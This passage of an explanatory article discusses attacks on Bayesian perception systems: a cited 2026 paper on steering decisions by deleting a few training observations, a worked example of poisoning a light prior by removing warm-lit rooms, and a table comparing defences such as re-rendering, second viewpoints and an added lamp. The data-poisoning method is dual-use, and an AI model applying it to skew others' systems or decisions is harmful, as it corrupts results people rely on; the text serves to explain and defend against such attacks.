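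Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, extended the method. Their attacker can target a single average, or the decision someone will base on the result, without specifying a whole posterior. Deleting a handful of observations can reverse such a decision. The gradient is a covariance under the posterior, as in the thermometer example, so the attacker needs only posterior samples and doesn't have to differentiate the sampler.

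Neither paper attacks a vision system, but a vision system also needs a source for its prior. Suppose a company estimates its prior for indoor light from photographs of 50 rooms, ten of them lit by warm lamps. If an attacker deletes those ten, the remaining data are all genuine, but the system will tend to misread grey objects in any warmly lit room. The attack therefore causes errors in ordinary scenes, whereas an adversarial scene has to be designed. Naveiro and colleagues note that a defender can use the attacker's calculation to find the few observations a decision depends on.

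### Which defences could work?

An adversarial scene is hardest to detect when its image is ordinary, as in the worst case for the model of light and reflectance. The table compares several checks on such a scene and on a faint pixel pattern.

| Check | Faint pixel pattern | Grey eraser in warm light | Distant table that seems stacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Render the inferred scene and compare it with the image | Can detect it | No | No |
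| Take a picture from a second viewpoint | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Add or move a known light | Possibly | Yes | Possibly, from the shadows |
| Use wider priors | Little effect | Lowers confidence only | Lowers confidence only |
| Ask a person to look at the image | Usually not fooled | May be fooled | May be fooled |

The natural check for a generative model is to compare its rendering with the image. This should expose many pixel attacks and some failures of the sampler, but not a scene whose image the wrong explanation reproduces perfectly. The check also gets weaker if the model can treat a poor fit as noise, so the flexible noise level that helped Bayes3D is a drawback here unless the system reports when that level is high.

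A second picture helps if the two explanations predict different changes. In the example with two tables, raising the camera from 3 to 6 units opens a one-unit gap between the tables in the supposed stack. An attacker could try to fool both views at once, but two known camera positions and a few matching corners are normally enough to calculate the corners' positions. Moving the camera does not help with the erasers, because their colours are equally misleading from every side.

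For the erasers, the system could switch on its own lamp. In the earlier example, a grey eraser with a reflectance of 0.6 under light of (1.0, 0.8, 0.5) gives an image value of (0.6, 0.48, 0.3). If a white lamp adds 0.5 to each channel, the image value becomes (0.9, 0.78, 0.6). Each channel increases by 0.3, and dividing that by the lamp's 0.5 gives the reflectance of 0.6. A tan eraser would have brightened by (0.3, 0.24, 0.15). This calculation assumes nothing about the original light, so it still works under unusual room light.

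Moving the light would also expose a face whose expression seems to change, because the system would infer conflicting expressions from the two pictures. Interpreting both pictures together is better, because the system then has to find a single face that fits both.

These checks need a system that can act on the scene, such as a robot that can move its camera or turn on a lamp. Software that receives a single photograph can't do this. It could use wider priors, which lower the model's confidence in its wrong answer without correcting it. That would be useful if low confidence led the system to wait or request help, but it would also do so more often in ordinary scenes.

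Asking for help usually means asking a person, which makes adversarial scenes that transfer to people worse than ordinary adversarial examples. A reviewer will correct a panda labelled "gibbon", but one who sees the same false stack of tables as the model will confirm the error, and their agreement will look like independent evidence. The miming lamp fooled most viewers, so most reviewers of that scene would have approved the wrong answer. A second viewpoint or control of the lamp would help reviewers more than another look at the same picture.
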